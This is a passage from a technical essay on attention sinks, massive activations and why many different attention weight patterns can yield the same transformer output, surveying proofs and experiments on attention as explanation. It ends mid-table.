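Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations (huge coordinates in a token's vector) arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and attention applies the same matrices to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) amplifies enormously. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the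 tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Each block adds its output to the token's running vector, so the huge coordinates persist until a block near the end cancels them.

Normalization then makes these tokens nearly identical. Current decoders normalize each token vector before it enters a head, dividing it by its norm and multiplying it by the square root of its number of coordinates. With four coordinates, the vector (1000, 2, −3, 1) becomes about (2, 0.004, −0.006, 0.002), and (1000, −5, 4, 2) becomes about (2, −0.010, 0.008, 0.004). These tokens therefore have almost the same keys in every text, so queries can easily match them. Their value vectors depend almost entirely on the few rows of $W_V$ that multiply the massive coordinates. If those rows are short or cancel one another, every such token gets a short value vector.

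Sinks can exist without massive activations, however. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and measured sinks with Gu and colleagues' metric. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio was 46.0%. Adding a normalization step to each block's output reduced the largest activation to 520, but the sink ratio was still 44.7%. Replacing normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the first token's vector had an ordinary length in a version of GPT-2 Medium without normalization, and suggested that some preference for attending to that token may remain.

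### What the value projection reads

If short value vectors come from short rows of $W_V$, those rows should be visible in a trained model's weights. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a pattern and calls it read-blindness. Heads and feed-forward blocks respond weakly to massive coordinates but keep adding to them, so no later block corrects their size.

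The researchers trained three Llama-style models and one with the Qwen3 architecture on 5 billion tokens each, with one fixed random seed. They counted a coordinate as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median size, which gave between 5 and 10 coordinates per model. Their main measure, erasure, compares the squared length of a coordinate's row in $W_V$ with the average over all rows. If that ratio is $r_k$ for coordinate *k*, then

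$$\text{era}_k = \frac{1}{1 + r_k}$$

An ordinary coordinate scores 0.5, and one that $W_V$ ignores completely scores 1.

The second measure, null occupancy, considers all directions in the space of token vectors, not only single rows. It starts from the directions to which $W_V$ responds most weakly. Each of them must have a squared stretching factor of at most 1% of the largest, and together they may account for at most 1% of the total. With *P* as the projection onto the space they span and $e_k$ as the unit vector along coordinate *k*, null occupancy is

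$$\eta_k = \|P e_k\|^2$$

A value of 1 would mean that the coordinate lies entirely in directions that $W_V$ barely reads. (This is a space of token vectors, unlike the left null space of *T*, which consists of changes to the attention weights.)

The table gives the median scores of the massive coordinates. The last column expresses erasure as a row's length relative to the root mean square of all rows.

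| Model | Erasure | Null occupancy | Relative row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 135M parameters | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama, 1.28B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Llama, 2.56B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

On both measures, nearly every massive coordinate scores higher than nearly every other coordinate. The pattern is clear, but "blindness" is a strong word for it, because the rows for massive coordinates are still more than half the usual length. Each coordinate's erasure score is also its highest across all layers, so other layers read it more strongly.

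Null occupancy is harder to interpret because the reported values don't fit the printed definition. In one variant of the 1.28B model, the researchers forced $W_V$ to be orthogonal, so it stretches all directions equally. No direction is then weak enough to qualify, and the formula gives 0, but the paper reports 0.50. The actual calculation must therefore differ from the definition in some way. This means a value of 0.72 can't be read as $W_V$ ignoring 72% of a coordinate, and only the comparison between massive and other coordinates is informative.

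Neither measure gives the length of a sink's value vector, but erasure allows a rough estimate. If other tokens' normalized vectors are spread evenly over the coordinates, rows about half the usual length would make a sink's value vector about half as long as other tokens' value vectors. The ratios in the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models are much lower, at 0.05 to 0.30. The massive coordinates' contributions may also cancel one another, or the short rows may be concentrated in the heads that have sinks. The scores can't be used to check for this concentration because they combine all heads in a layer.

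The orthogonal variant also shows that a model can perform about as well without this feature of $W_V$. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 14.24, compared with 14.21 for the ordinary model. Massive activations remained almost as large, and the query projection and feed-forward blocks still read them weakly.

### Zeroing a sink and masking it

A token with a small value vector adds little content, but removing it can still change the output. In the running example, masking token 1 (excluding it before the softmax) raised the output from 0.10 to 0.50. Setting its value to zero changes nothing, because the value is already 0.

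The general formula separates these two effects. Let $\bar y_i$ be the output that the head would produce with token 1 masked. Then

$$y_i = \alpha_{i1} f(x_1) + (1 - \alpha_{i1})\,\bar y_i$$

Value zeroing, which scores tokens by zeroing their value vectors, deletes the first term, so it would give token 1 no importance. Masking also deletes the first term, but it removes the factor $1 - \alpha_{i1}$ from the second as well. For a sink with a weight of 0.95, this makes the contribution of the remaining tokens 20 times as large, even though the sink itself contributes no content.

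This control depends on the text. Guo and colleagues describe a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on GitHub code. Zeroing its output raised prediction error substantially on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result confirms that the head was adding little there, but it doesn't show that the sink was dispensable, because masking the sink would have forced the head to write something into every update instead of almost nothing.

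Gu and colleagues came closer to testing this. In some of their small models, they replaced the natural sink with a learned token or with learned keys and values. When they removed these after training, the models had no sink at the first token and made significantly worse predictions. Some of the decline could come from losing the learned values, but these models had directed most of their spare attention to the removed parts, so losing the control factor probably matters too.

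### Designs that reduce sinks

If sinks act as a volume control, a model with an explicit control should need them less. Gated attention provides one by multiplying a head's output by a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the model computes from the current token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with such gates had no attention sink when most of the gate values were near zero. Sun and colleagues compared several types of gate in their 7-billion-parameter setup.

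| Gate | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent, one per channel | 4.5 | 202 | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent, one per head | 6.4 | 186 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent, one per token for all heads | 31.2 | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed after training, one per head | 41.3 | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Dependent on position only, per channel or head not specified | 41.1 | 1,755 | 10.1 |

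Only gates that respond to the input and can differ between heads nearly eliminate sinks. This is what we would expect if sinks serve to reduce the output of individual heads in some contexts but not others.

The sum-to-1 rule only partly explains sinks, though. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary softmax and no gates, but counted prediction errors only at positions after roughly the first thousand tokens. Its sink ratio was 13.0%, with the same perplexity of 10.1. They infer that sinks mainly help heads that specialize in nearby words to ignore distant ones, and that models learn this behavior from short contexts.

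When a model gates a head's output, the attention heatmap doesn't show how much the gate shrinks that output. Suppose a gated version of the running example gives tokens 2 and 3 weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and token 1 practically none. A gate of 0.2 would reduce the output from 0.50 to 0.10, the same as before. The heatmap now highlights the tokens that supply the content, but it would look the same with a gate of 0.001, when the head does almost nothing. To measure contributions in such a model, the norm has to include the gate. With one gate per channel, a token's transformed value vector even depends on which token is being updated, because each update scales its coordinates differently.

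By contrast, a gate on the value vectors that depends only on the token supplying the value scales that token's vector by the same factor for every update. It can make a token a good sink, but it can't turn a head off for one update and leave it on for the next, so by the formula the head would still need a sink for its attention weight.

Learned sink terms keep the softmax but give the spare weight a place outside the text. The added position with a value of zero in Gu and colleagues' experiment is one example, and its only effect is an extra term in the denominator:

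$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i*}} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $s_{i*}$ is the score of the added key. If token 1 in the running example were such a term, the two real tokens would keep their weights of 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 0.20. The missing 0.80 would show how much the head had reduced its output. A plot that rescales the real tokens' weights to sum to 1 would lose this information.

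Sigmoid attention computes each weight independently, between 0 and 1, so the weights need not sum to 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues found that it lowered the sink ratio from 45.1% to 2.5%, while validation loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. When they rescaled sigmoid weights to sum to 1 in a smaller model, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads. Without rescaling, ten tokens can each have a weight of 0.9, or all can have weights near zero. Each weight is therefore not a share of a total, and it still doesn't include the length of the value vector.

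## Why many attention patterns give the same output

Even if all transformed value vectors had the same length, different attention weights could often produce the same head output. Recovering the weights for one query means solving for one unknown per token. In BERT-base, a head's output gives at most 64 independent equations, and the rule that the weights sum to 1 adds one more. An input of 66 or more tokens therefore has more unknowns than equations.

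Brunner and colleagues turned this count into a proof. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if no other weights would give the same output with the same value vectors. The head always computes one set of weights from its queries and keys, but other sets might have produced exactly the same output.

### The proof without constraints

Let *n* be the number of tokens, *d* the head dimension, and *V* the matrix whose rows are the head's value vectors. Then $T = VW_O$.

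The proof starts with the rank of *T*. If some combination of the rows of *V* equals zero, the same combination of the rows of *T* equals zero too, because multiplying zero by $W_O$ gives zero. So *T* can't have more independent rows than *V*, which has *n* rows and *d* columns:

$$\text{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d)$$

Brunner and colleagues leave out the value bias, but it makes no difference here, since *V* has *d* columns with or without it.

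The rank fixes the size of the left null space. Suppose *T* has rank *r*, and pick *r* independent rows. Each of the other *n* − *r* rows is a weighted sum of these, so each gives a combination of rows that equals zero. The *n* − *r* combinations are independent, because each has a non-zero entry for a row that none of the others uses. The rank-nullity theorem guarantees that there are no further independent ones, so

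$$\dim \text{LN}(T) = n - \text{rank}(T) \ge \max(n - d,\, 0)$$

where LN stands for the left null space. Now take the weights for one query as a row vector $\alpha$ and add any vector $\delta$ from this space:

$$(\alpha + \delta)T = \alpha T + \delta T = \alpha T$$

The output is the same, and every later step of the model receives only that output, so the final prediction is also the same. Any multiple of $\delta$ works too, so there are infinitely many alternatives. Each query's weights can also change independently of other queries' weights.

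In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) also prove the converse, that if the left null space contains only the zero vector, no two sets of weights give the same output.

The proof holds each head's output fixed, but the next step of the model receives only the sum over heads. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many sets of head contributions add up to the same vector. This does not necessarily mean that more attention patterns give the same output. In BERT-base, the 12 heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, as many as the token vector has. If the combined output matrix is invertible, that matrix and the sum together determine each head's output.

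### Adding the rule that weights sum to 1

Adding most vectors in the left null space of *T* to the attention weights would break the softmax rule that weights sum to 1. Without token 3 in the running example, softmax gives tokens 1 and 2 weights of about 0.84 and 0.16. Their values are 0 and +1, so the output is about 0.16. Changing token 1's weight alone doesn't change the output, so the left null space has one dimension. But the weights would then no longer sum to 1, so 0.84 and 0.16 are the only weights softmax allows that give this output.

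Brunner and colleagues handle the rule by appending a column of ones to *T*. A change $\delta$ that satisfies $\delta\,[T, 1] = 0$ leaves the output fixed and has entries that sum to zero, so the new weights still sum to 1. The extra column can raise the rank by at most one, which gives

$$\dim \text{LN}([T, 1]) \ge \max(n - d - 1,\, 0)$$

There are always other attention patterns that give the same output once the input is longer than the head dimension plus one, which for BERT-base means 66 tokens or more. Naim and Asher reach the same threshold, although their printed proof uses a maximum where it should use a minimum.

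In the full running example, the rows of $[T, 1]$ are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The matrix has rank 2, so its left null space has 3 − 2 = 1 dimension. It consists of the multiples of (2, −1, −1), because twice the first row minus the other two is (0, 0).

Sigmoid attention doesn't require the weights to sum to 1, so any change in the left null space of *T* leaves the output the same, as long as each weight stays between 0 and 1. Token 1 could therefore have any weight in that range without affecting the output or the other two weights.

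### How far the weights can move

Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, a small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive, so alternatives exist whenever $[T, 1]$ has a non-trivial left null space. For a direction $\delta$, the longest step is the one at which the first weight reaches zero:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, \delta_j < 0} \frac{\alpha_j}{|\delta_j|}$$

Along (2, −1, −1), the weights of tokens 2 and 3 fall from 0.15 and 0.05 at the same rate. Token 3's weight reaches zero first, so the limit is 0.05. In the opposite direction, token 1's weight falls from 0.80 at twice that rate, so the limit is 0.40. The table shows both ends of the range and two sets of weights between them.

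| Multiple of (2, −1, −1) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 (original weights) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| −0.40 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Token 1's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.90, though softmax can only get arbitrarily close to either limit, never reach it. A heatmap of the last row would highlight tokens 2 and 3 and leave token 1 blank.

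Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, constructed such alternatives for a small trained transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they formed 1,000 random combinations of vectors from the left null space of $[T, 1]$ and scaled them so that no weight turned negative. They also ask whether the head's own queries and keys could ever produce these weights.

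The range of weights that give the same output shrinks when one token holds nearly all the weight. Suppose the weights in the running example were 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, with an output of 0.97. Adding 0.01 times (2, −1, −1) reduces token 3's weight to zero, and subtracting 0.005 times the same vector reduces token 1's to zero. Token 2's weight must therefore lie between 0.97 and 0.985, so all the possible heatmaps would look almost the same.

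Concentrated weights can also leave much more room for change. If the weights were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output would be 0, and it would still be 0 if token 1's weight fell to 0 and the other two tokens had 0.50 each. A token's weight can fall to 0 without changing the output whenever the output is a weighted average of the other tokens' transformed value vectors. Here, 0 is an average of +1 and −1. An output of 0.97 doesn't meet this condition when the other tokens' values are 0 and −1, because no weighted average of those values is above 0.

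Attention sinks often hold most of a head's weight and have short value vectors, in which case the head's output is close to zero. Another attention pattern could move the sink's weight to other tokens and give the same output only if some weighted average of those tokens' value vectors were equally close to zero. If those vectors all point in similar directions, as they do in some decoder heads, no such average exists and most of the weight must stay on the sink.

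The same stepping procedure shows how different two equivalent patterns can be. Each step moves the weights along a null direction until one reaches zero, then removes that token. The step can be repeated as long as more than *d* + 1 tokens remain, so the procedure ends with at most *d* + 1 tokens, a result known in geometry as Carathéodory's theorem. In BERT-base, weights spread over 512 tokens can always be replaced by weights on at most 65 of them without changing the output. Which tokens remain depends on the directions chosen. In the running example, *d* + 1 is 2, and one end of the range uses tokens 1 and 2 while the other uses tokens 2 and 3.

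### Decoders, where tokens see only what came before

BERT lets every token attend to the whole input, while a decoder's causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes the decoder's attention matrix *A* as having zeros above the diagonal and rows that sum to 1. An alternative set of weights must also respect the mask, so it can't move weight to a later token.

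The proof extends to this case if we apply it to one row at a time. The weights for token *i* multiply only the first *i* rows of *T*. With $T_{1:i}$ for those rows,

$$\dim \text{LN}([T_{1:i}, 1]) \ge \max(i - d - 1,\, 0)$$

In a decoder, the first token's weight is always 1. The weights for tokens up to position *d* + 1 are unique if the vectors they multiply are different enough that the rows of $[T_{1:i}, 1]$ are linearly independent. From position *d* + 2 on, there are always other weights that give the same output. If the running example were a decoder, token 2 would attend only to the values 0 and +1 and have unique weights, while token 3 would attend to all three values and could have any weights in the table's range. With a head dimension of 128 and 1,024 tokens, the weights for at least 895 of the tokens are not unique.

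Repeated words can make the weights non-unique much earlier. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B encode a token's position by rotating its query and key but not its value vector, as Krishnan and Schulz (2026) explain in *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*. In the first layer, two occurrences of "the" therefore have identical value vectors, and weight can move from one to the other without changing the output. In later layers the two vectors differ because each includes information from its own context.

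### The null space in longer inputs

Head dimensions have grown much more slowly than input lengths. Brunner and colleagues tested BERT on passages of up to 128 tokens, but noted that question-answering systems already used 512. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) studies experimental models with 0.6 billion parameters and head dimensions of 128, 256 and 512 on inputs of 32K tokens. The table gives the guaranteed number of dimensions, taking 32K as 32,768. For decoders, the numbers apply to the last token, which attends to the whole input.

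| Model | Head dimension | Tokens | Left null space of *T* | With weights summing to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64 | 128 | 64 | 63 |
| BERT-base | 64 | 512 | 448 | 447 |
| Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-13B | 128 | 1,024 | 896 | 895 |
| 0.6B test model | 128 | 32,768 | 32,640 | 32,639 |
| 0.6B test model | 512 | 32,768 | 32,256 | 32,255 |

For BERT-base with 128 tokens, half of the independent directions in which a row of attention weights can change have no effect on the output. At 32,768 tokens, the proportion is 99.6% with a head dimension of 128 and still 98.4% with a head dimension of 512. These proportions don't measure how far the weights can move in each direction. A row with nearly all its weight on one token may have thousands of directions that don't affect the output, but its weights can hardly move along them.

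*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) states that the output needs at least *n* − 1 dimensions to keep all possible attention patterns over *n* tokens distinguishable, so a million-token input would require a vector with about a million coordinates. The paper uses this requirement to argue for letting models attend to only a few tokens. This requirement is correct, but a model may not need to distinguish all those patterns. Attending to fewer tokens also wouldn't make the weights unique unless the number of selected tokens fell to about the head dimension.

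### Exact and numerical rank

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the dimension of the null space. If *T* has rank below *d*, the null space is larger than this bound. A computer can't determine the rank exactly because rounding turns zeros into tiny nonzero numbers.

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition. It provides a set of perpendicular directions for weight changes, $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, each of length 1 and each with its own singular value:

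$$\|u_k T\| = \sigma_k$$

A step of length 1 along $u_k$ shifts the output by $\sigma_k$. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, define the left null space as the span of the directions with a singular value of zero. In practice, someone has to choose a cut-off below which a computed singular value counts as zero. The numerical rank is the number of singular values above that cut-off.

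Bhardwaj and colleagues set the cut-off at the product of the largest singular value, the larger dimension of *T*, and the rounding precision of 32-bit numbers (about 0.00000012). Their token vectors have 512 coordinates, so for inputs of up to 512 tokens, the cut-off is about 0.00006 times the largest singular value. A direction 10,000 times weaker than the strongest therefore still adds to the rank.

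They measured the rank of *T* in the first head of a one-layer transformer with a head dimension of 64, using 100 film reviews truncated to each length tested. The rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64 and stayed at 64 for longer inputs, which is the highest rank the theorem allows. In a second model, they widened the value vectors to 512 coordinates, which should permit unique weights up to 512 tokens. The rank matched the number of tokens only up to about 380, so the weights stopped being unique at a shorter length than the width alone would suggest. They suggest that words that occur together have similar vectors, so a longer text is more likely to contain a vector that is a combination of others.

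Even when $[T, 1]$ has full numerical rank, very different weights can also give almost the same output. If the three tokens of the running example have the two-dimensional vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.001), the rows of $[T, 1]$ are now independent, so only the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give exactly (0.10, 0.00005). But weights of 0, 0.55 and 0.45 give (0.10, 0.00045), which changes the output by 0.0004 while token 1's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.

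Naim and Asher allow for limited precision by treating weights as equivalent if they are close to each other and lead to nearly the same prediction. This covers rounding errors in the weights, but not this example, where the weights are far apart even though the outputs are nearly the same.

### Measured ranks in recent models

Near-dependence of this kind would matter a lot if value vectors occupied only a few of their available directions. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from research on compressing the key-value cache, where a decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. These studies measure *V* instead of *T*, but *T* can't have a higher rank than *V*.

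Krishnan and Schulz ran Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B on 1,024-token passages from Wikipedia and found that every head's value matrix had the full rank of 128. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) likewise reports that value matrices are typically close to full rank when the input is longer than the head dimension. So in these models, the exact null space is about as small as the theorem permits.

The singular values don't fall off much either. In layer 15 of Mistral-7B, the largest singular value for the value vectors was only 2.7 times the smallest, compared with 28.2 times for the key vectors. Reproducing the value vectors to within 10% took 126 of the 128 directions, and to within 20% took 118. For the key vectors, 100 and 69 were enough. But Krishnan and Schulz pooled the layer's eight sets of value vectors for this measurement. If each set has its own strong and weak directions, pooling evens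 them out, so the singular values for a single head could fall off more steeply.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Cache*, computed singular values separately for each head of Qwen3-4B, using 12 documents of 768 tokens. Before doing so, they removed the first position, because it acts as a sink, and subtracted each head's mean vector. Subtracting the mean happens to suit the question of whether attention weights are unique, because when a change in the weights sums to zero, anything the value vectors all share cancels out and only their differences from the mean affect the output.

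| Vectors | Directions holding 90% of the variance, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Keys | 43 |
| Values | 77 |
| Random vectors with no preferred direction | 103 |

The count of 77 is far lower than Krishnan and Schulz's 126, but the two counts use different cut-offs. An error of 10% in length leaves out only 1% of the squared length, whereas Chen and colleagues leave out 10% of the variance, which is a squared quantity. Their 51 weakest directions together hold about that tenth of the variance, so a typical one has a singular value about half the root mean square of all 128. Changing the weights along such a direction noticeably shifts the output.

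There is no single cut-off below which a weak direction stops mattering to the model. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reviews conflicting results. In some studies, compressing the values severely damaged accuracy, while others achieved partial compression with acceptable degradation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that cutting the key and value projections below the head dimension ruined the generated text, although the matrix that combines queries and keys had seemed compressible. The test cut keys and values together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cutting the values, but it suggests that treating small singular values as zero may be unsafe.

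For long inputs, the cut-off for counting a direction as free has little effect on the total. With 767 tokens and a head dimension of 128, Qwen3-4B has at least 767 − 129 = 638 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Counting the 51 weakest directions as free would raise the total only to 689. The cut-off matters more for inputs shorter than the head dimension. The theorem does not guarantee any alternatives there, so the weights have freedom only if the value vectors are nearly or exactly dependent.

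## Whether the alternative patterns count against attention as an explanation

The theorem alone doesn't settle whether attention weights explain a model's output. Even if other weights would give the same output, concluding that the actual weights don't explain it requires two more assumptions. The first is that the model can produce the other weights, and the second is that weights explain an output only if no other weights would give it. Researchers have disputed both assumptions since 2019.

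### The search for different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. Their networks were bidirectional LSTMs, not transformers. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention step then averages the hidden states into the vector that the classifier uses. Each prediction has one row of attention weights, whereas a transformer has a grid of them for every head and layer. Most of the tasks were binary classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes.

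"Attention is not Explanation" kept the trained network and its hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. One test shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Another searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. The difference between weights was measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for patterns that give weight to no token in common. In the running example, the divergence between the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and their alternative 0, 0.55 and 0.45 is 0.43.

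For many texts, the search came close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the original attention puts the most weight on "waste" and the alternative puts the most on "was", but the prediction is 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights for this review changes the prediction by a median of 0.006. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words indicate the diagnosis, so moving weight off them changes the prediction.

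These alternatives are much easier to find than the ones in the theorem. With two classes, the classifier multiplies the averaged hidden state by a learned vector $\theta$ and turns the result into a probability with a function $\sigma$:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Each word contributes a single number, $\theta \cdot h_t$, just as each token does in the running example. Keeping the prediction fixed and making the weights sum to 1 impose one equation each, so the weights of a text with *n* words can change in at least *n* − 2 independent directions. For an average film review in the IMDb collection, which has 179 words, that means at least 177 directions. The theorem instead requires every coordinate of a head's output to stay fixed, because later layers of a transformer may use any of them.

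The shuffling result may also arise because each hidden state contains information from the whole text, which could make the numbers $\theta \cdot h_t$ so similar that any weights give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this, and their comparison with a simpler network that processes each word separately supports it. They ranked words by how strongly each one affects the prediction when the attention weights are held fixed, and compared this ranking with the weights. On IMDb, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for the simpler network.

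### Alternatives from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for every text. Jain and Wallace themselves acknowledged that their alternatives might be unlikely under the trained attention module. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, a real alternative is a trained model that produces different weights across all texts, so they trained such an adversary to minimize

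$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary *a* and the original model *b*. The second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards that distance more.

They also gave every word the same weight to check whether the tasks needed attention. This hardly affected the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The table gives F1 scores for the other four datasets. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and the diabetes and anaemia data are discharge summaries.

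| Dataset | Original model | Uniform weights | Best adversary with divergence above 0.4 | Most divergent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.645 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.888 |

A trained model can therefore match the original while using clearly different weights. Using weights that barely overlap with the original's hurts performance substantially on the medical tasks, where learned attention helps most, but only slightly on the film reviews. On IMDb, the most divergent adversary loses only 0.014, even though its divergence of 0.691 is close to the maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that weights are easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but they say the text-by-text search makes this look considerably easier than it is.

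Their other evidence for the original weights comes from a simple network that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from another model. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. This suggests that the original weights pick out informative words and the adversary's don't. But a word can be informative for the task without being the reason for the LSTM's prediction, so the test is weak evidence that the weights are faithful.

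Training an adversary also changes its hidden states, so the words that gain weight may come to carry the information needed for the prediction. In that case the adversary isn't an alternative in the theorem's sense, which requires the same value vectors. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) compares adversaries that inherit a trained model's parameters with entirely new ones. Both kinds reached a high divergence, but those with inherited parameters performed much worse. This fits the idea that successful adversaries rely partly on changing the vectors.

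Tasks with more possible answers seem to allow fewer alternative attention patterns. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different weights for question answering and for inference between sentences. This is a reason not to generalize from two-class tasks, although a failed search doesn't prove that no alternatives exist. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the evidence in this dispute comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text.

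### Alternatives from queries and keys

For transformers, Bhardwaj and colleagues ask whether a head's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. The scores for all *n* tokens form a matrix

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where the rows of *Q* and *K* are the queries and keys, and $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in each. The rank of *S* is therefore at most $d_k$. With 128 tokens and keys of 64 numbers, *S* has 128 rows but at most 64 independent ones. Brunner and colleagues did not check whether their alternative weights could come from such a matrix.

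Bhardwaj and colleagues start without the softmax and treat the scores themselves as the weights. They pick $d_k$ independent rows $a_1, \ldots, a_{d_k}$ and write every other row as a combination of them, $a_j = \sum_i \lambda_i^j a_i$. To each picked row they add a change $\delta_i$ from the left null space of *T*, and to every other row the same combination of those changes:

$$a_j + \delta_j = \sum_i \lambda_i^j\,(a_i + \delta_i)$$

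Every $\delta_j$ is also in the left null space, so the output stays the same. All the new rows are combinations of $d_k$ rows, so the rank is still at most $d_k$. Therefore, without the softmax, alternative patterns exist despite the rank limit.

With the softmax, the limit applies to the logarithms of the weights. Adding a constant to all the scores in a row doesn't change its weights, so the scores behind a given set of weights are

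$$s_{ij} = \log \alpha_{ij} + c_i$$

for any constants $c_i$. The head can produce the weights only if some choice of constants brings the rank of this matrix down to $d_k$ or less. The rank of the weights themselves is no guide, because the softmax can turn a matrix of rank 2 into one of full rank, as *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) proves.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this test to the alternatives they had constructed for film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. Every score matrix had full rank, so queries and keys of 64 numbers could not have produced any of them. But Bhardwaj and colleagues had chosen the changes for each row at random, so full rank was the expected result. Other alternatives might still pass the test. They only "postulate" that smaller keys make the weights more nearly unique.

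If keys and values have the same dimension, as in BERT-base, the softmax can generally still produce alternative weights that give the same outputs. Changing the keys slightly changes the weights and the outputs. Each query has 64 coordinates to adjust and each output has 64 to restore, so some query usually restores its output exactly. With more than 65 tokens, some of these changes produce new weights, not just the same weights from different keys and queries. The running example works the same way with one-dimensional queries and keys.

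| Case | Keys | Query | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A, original keys | 2.77, 1.10, 0 | 1 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Query A, changed keys | 0.47, 0.34, 0 | 1 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Query B, original keys | 2.77, 1.10, 0 | −1 | 0.04, 0.24, 0.72 | −0.48 |
| Query B, changed keys | 0.47, 0.34, 0 | −3.63 | 0.12, 0.20, 0.68 | −0.48 |

When keys have fewer dimensions than values, a query has too few coordinates to restore its output by itself, which supports the postulate. But counting unknowns and equations over all tokens suggests that, with 128 tokens and 64-dimensional values, alternative patterns generally exist unless the key dimension is below 38. The rank limit therefore rules out many alternatives, but it doesn't make an ordinary head's weights unique.

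The changed queries and keys would also require different learned matrices, which would alter the head's weights on every other text. So Wiegreffe and Pinter can still object that an alternative attention pattern for one text isn't yet an alternative model.

### Two redesigned layers

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two changes to the transformer layer. The first shortens the queries and keys but not the values. The second widens each head's value vectors to 512 numbers, which keeps the weights unique for longer inputs, and adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them.

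They trained one-layer models on ten text-classification datasets with key dimensions from 1 to 256. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the standard key dimension, 64, and the smallest, 1.

| Dataset | Regular values, key 64 | Regular values, key 1 | Wide values, key 64 | Wide values, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 80.3 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| TREC | 78.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
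| SST | 57.4 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
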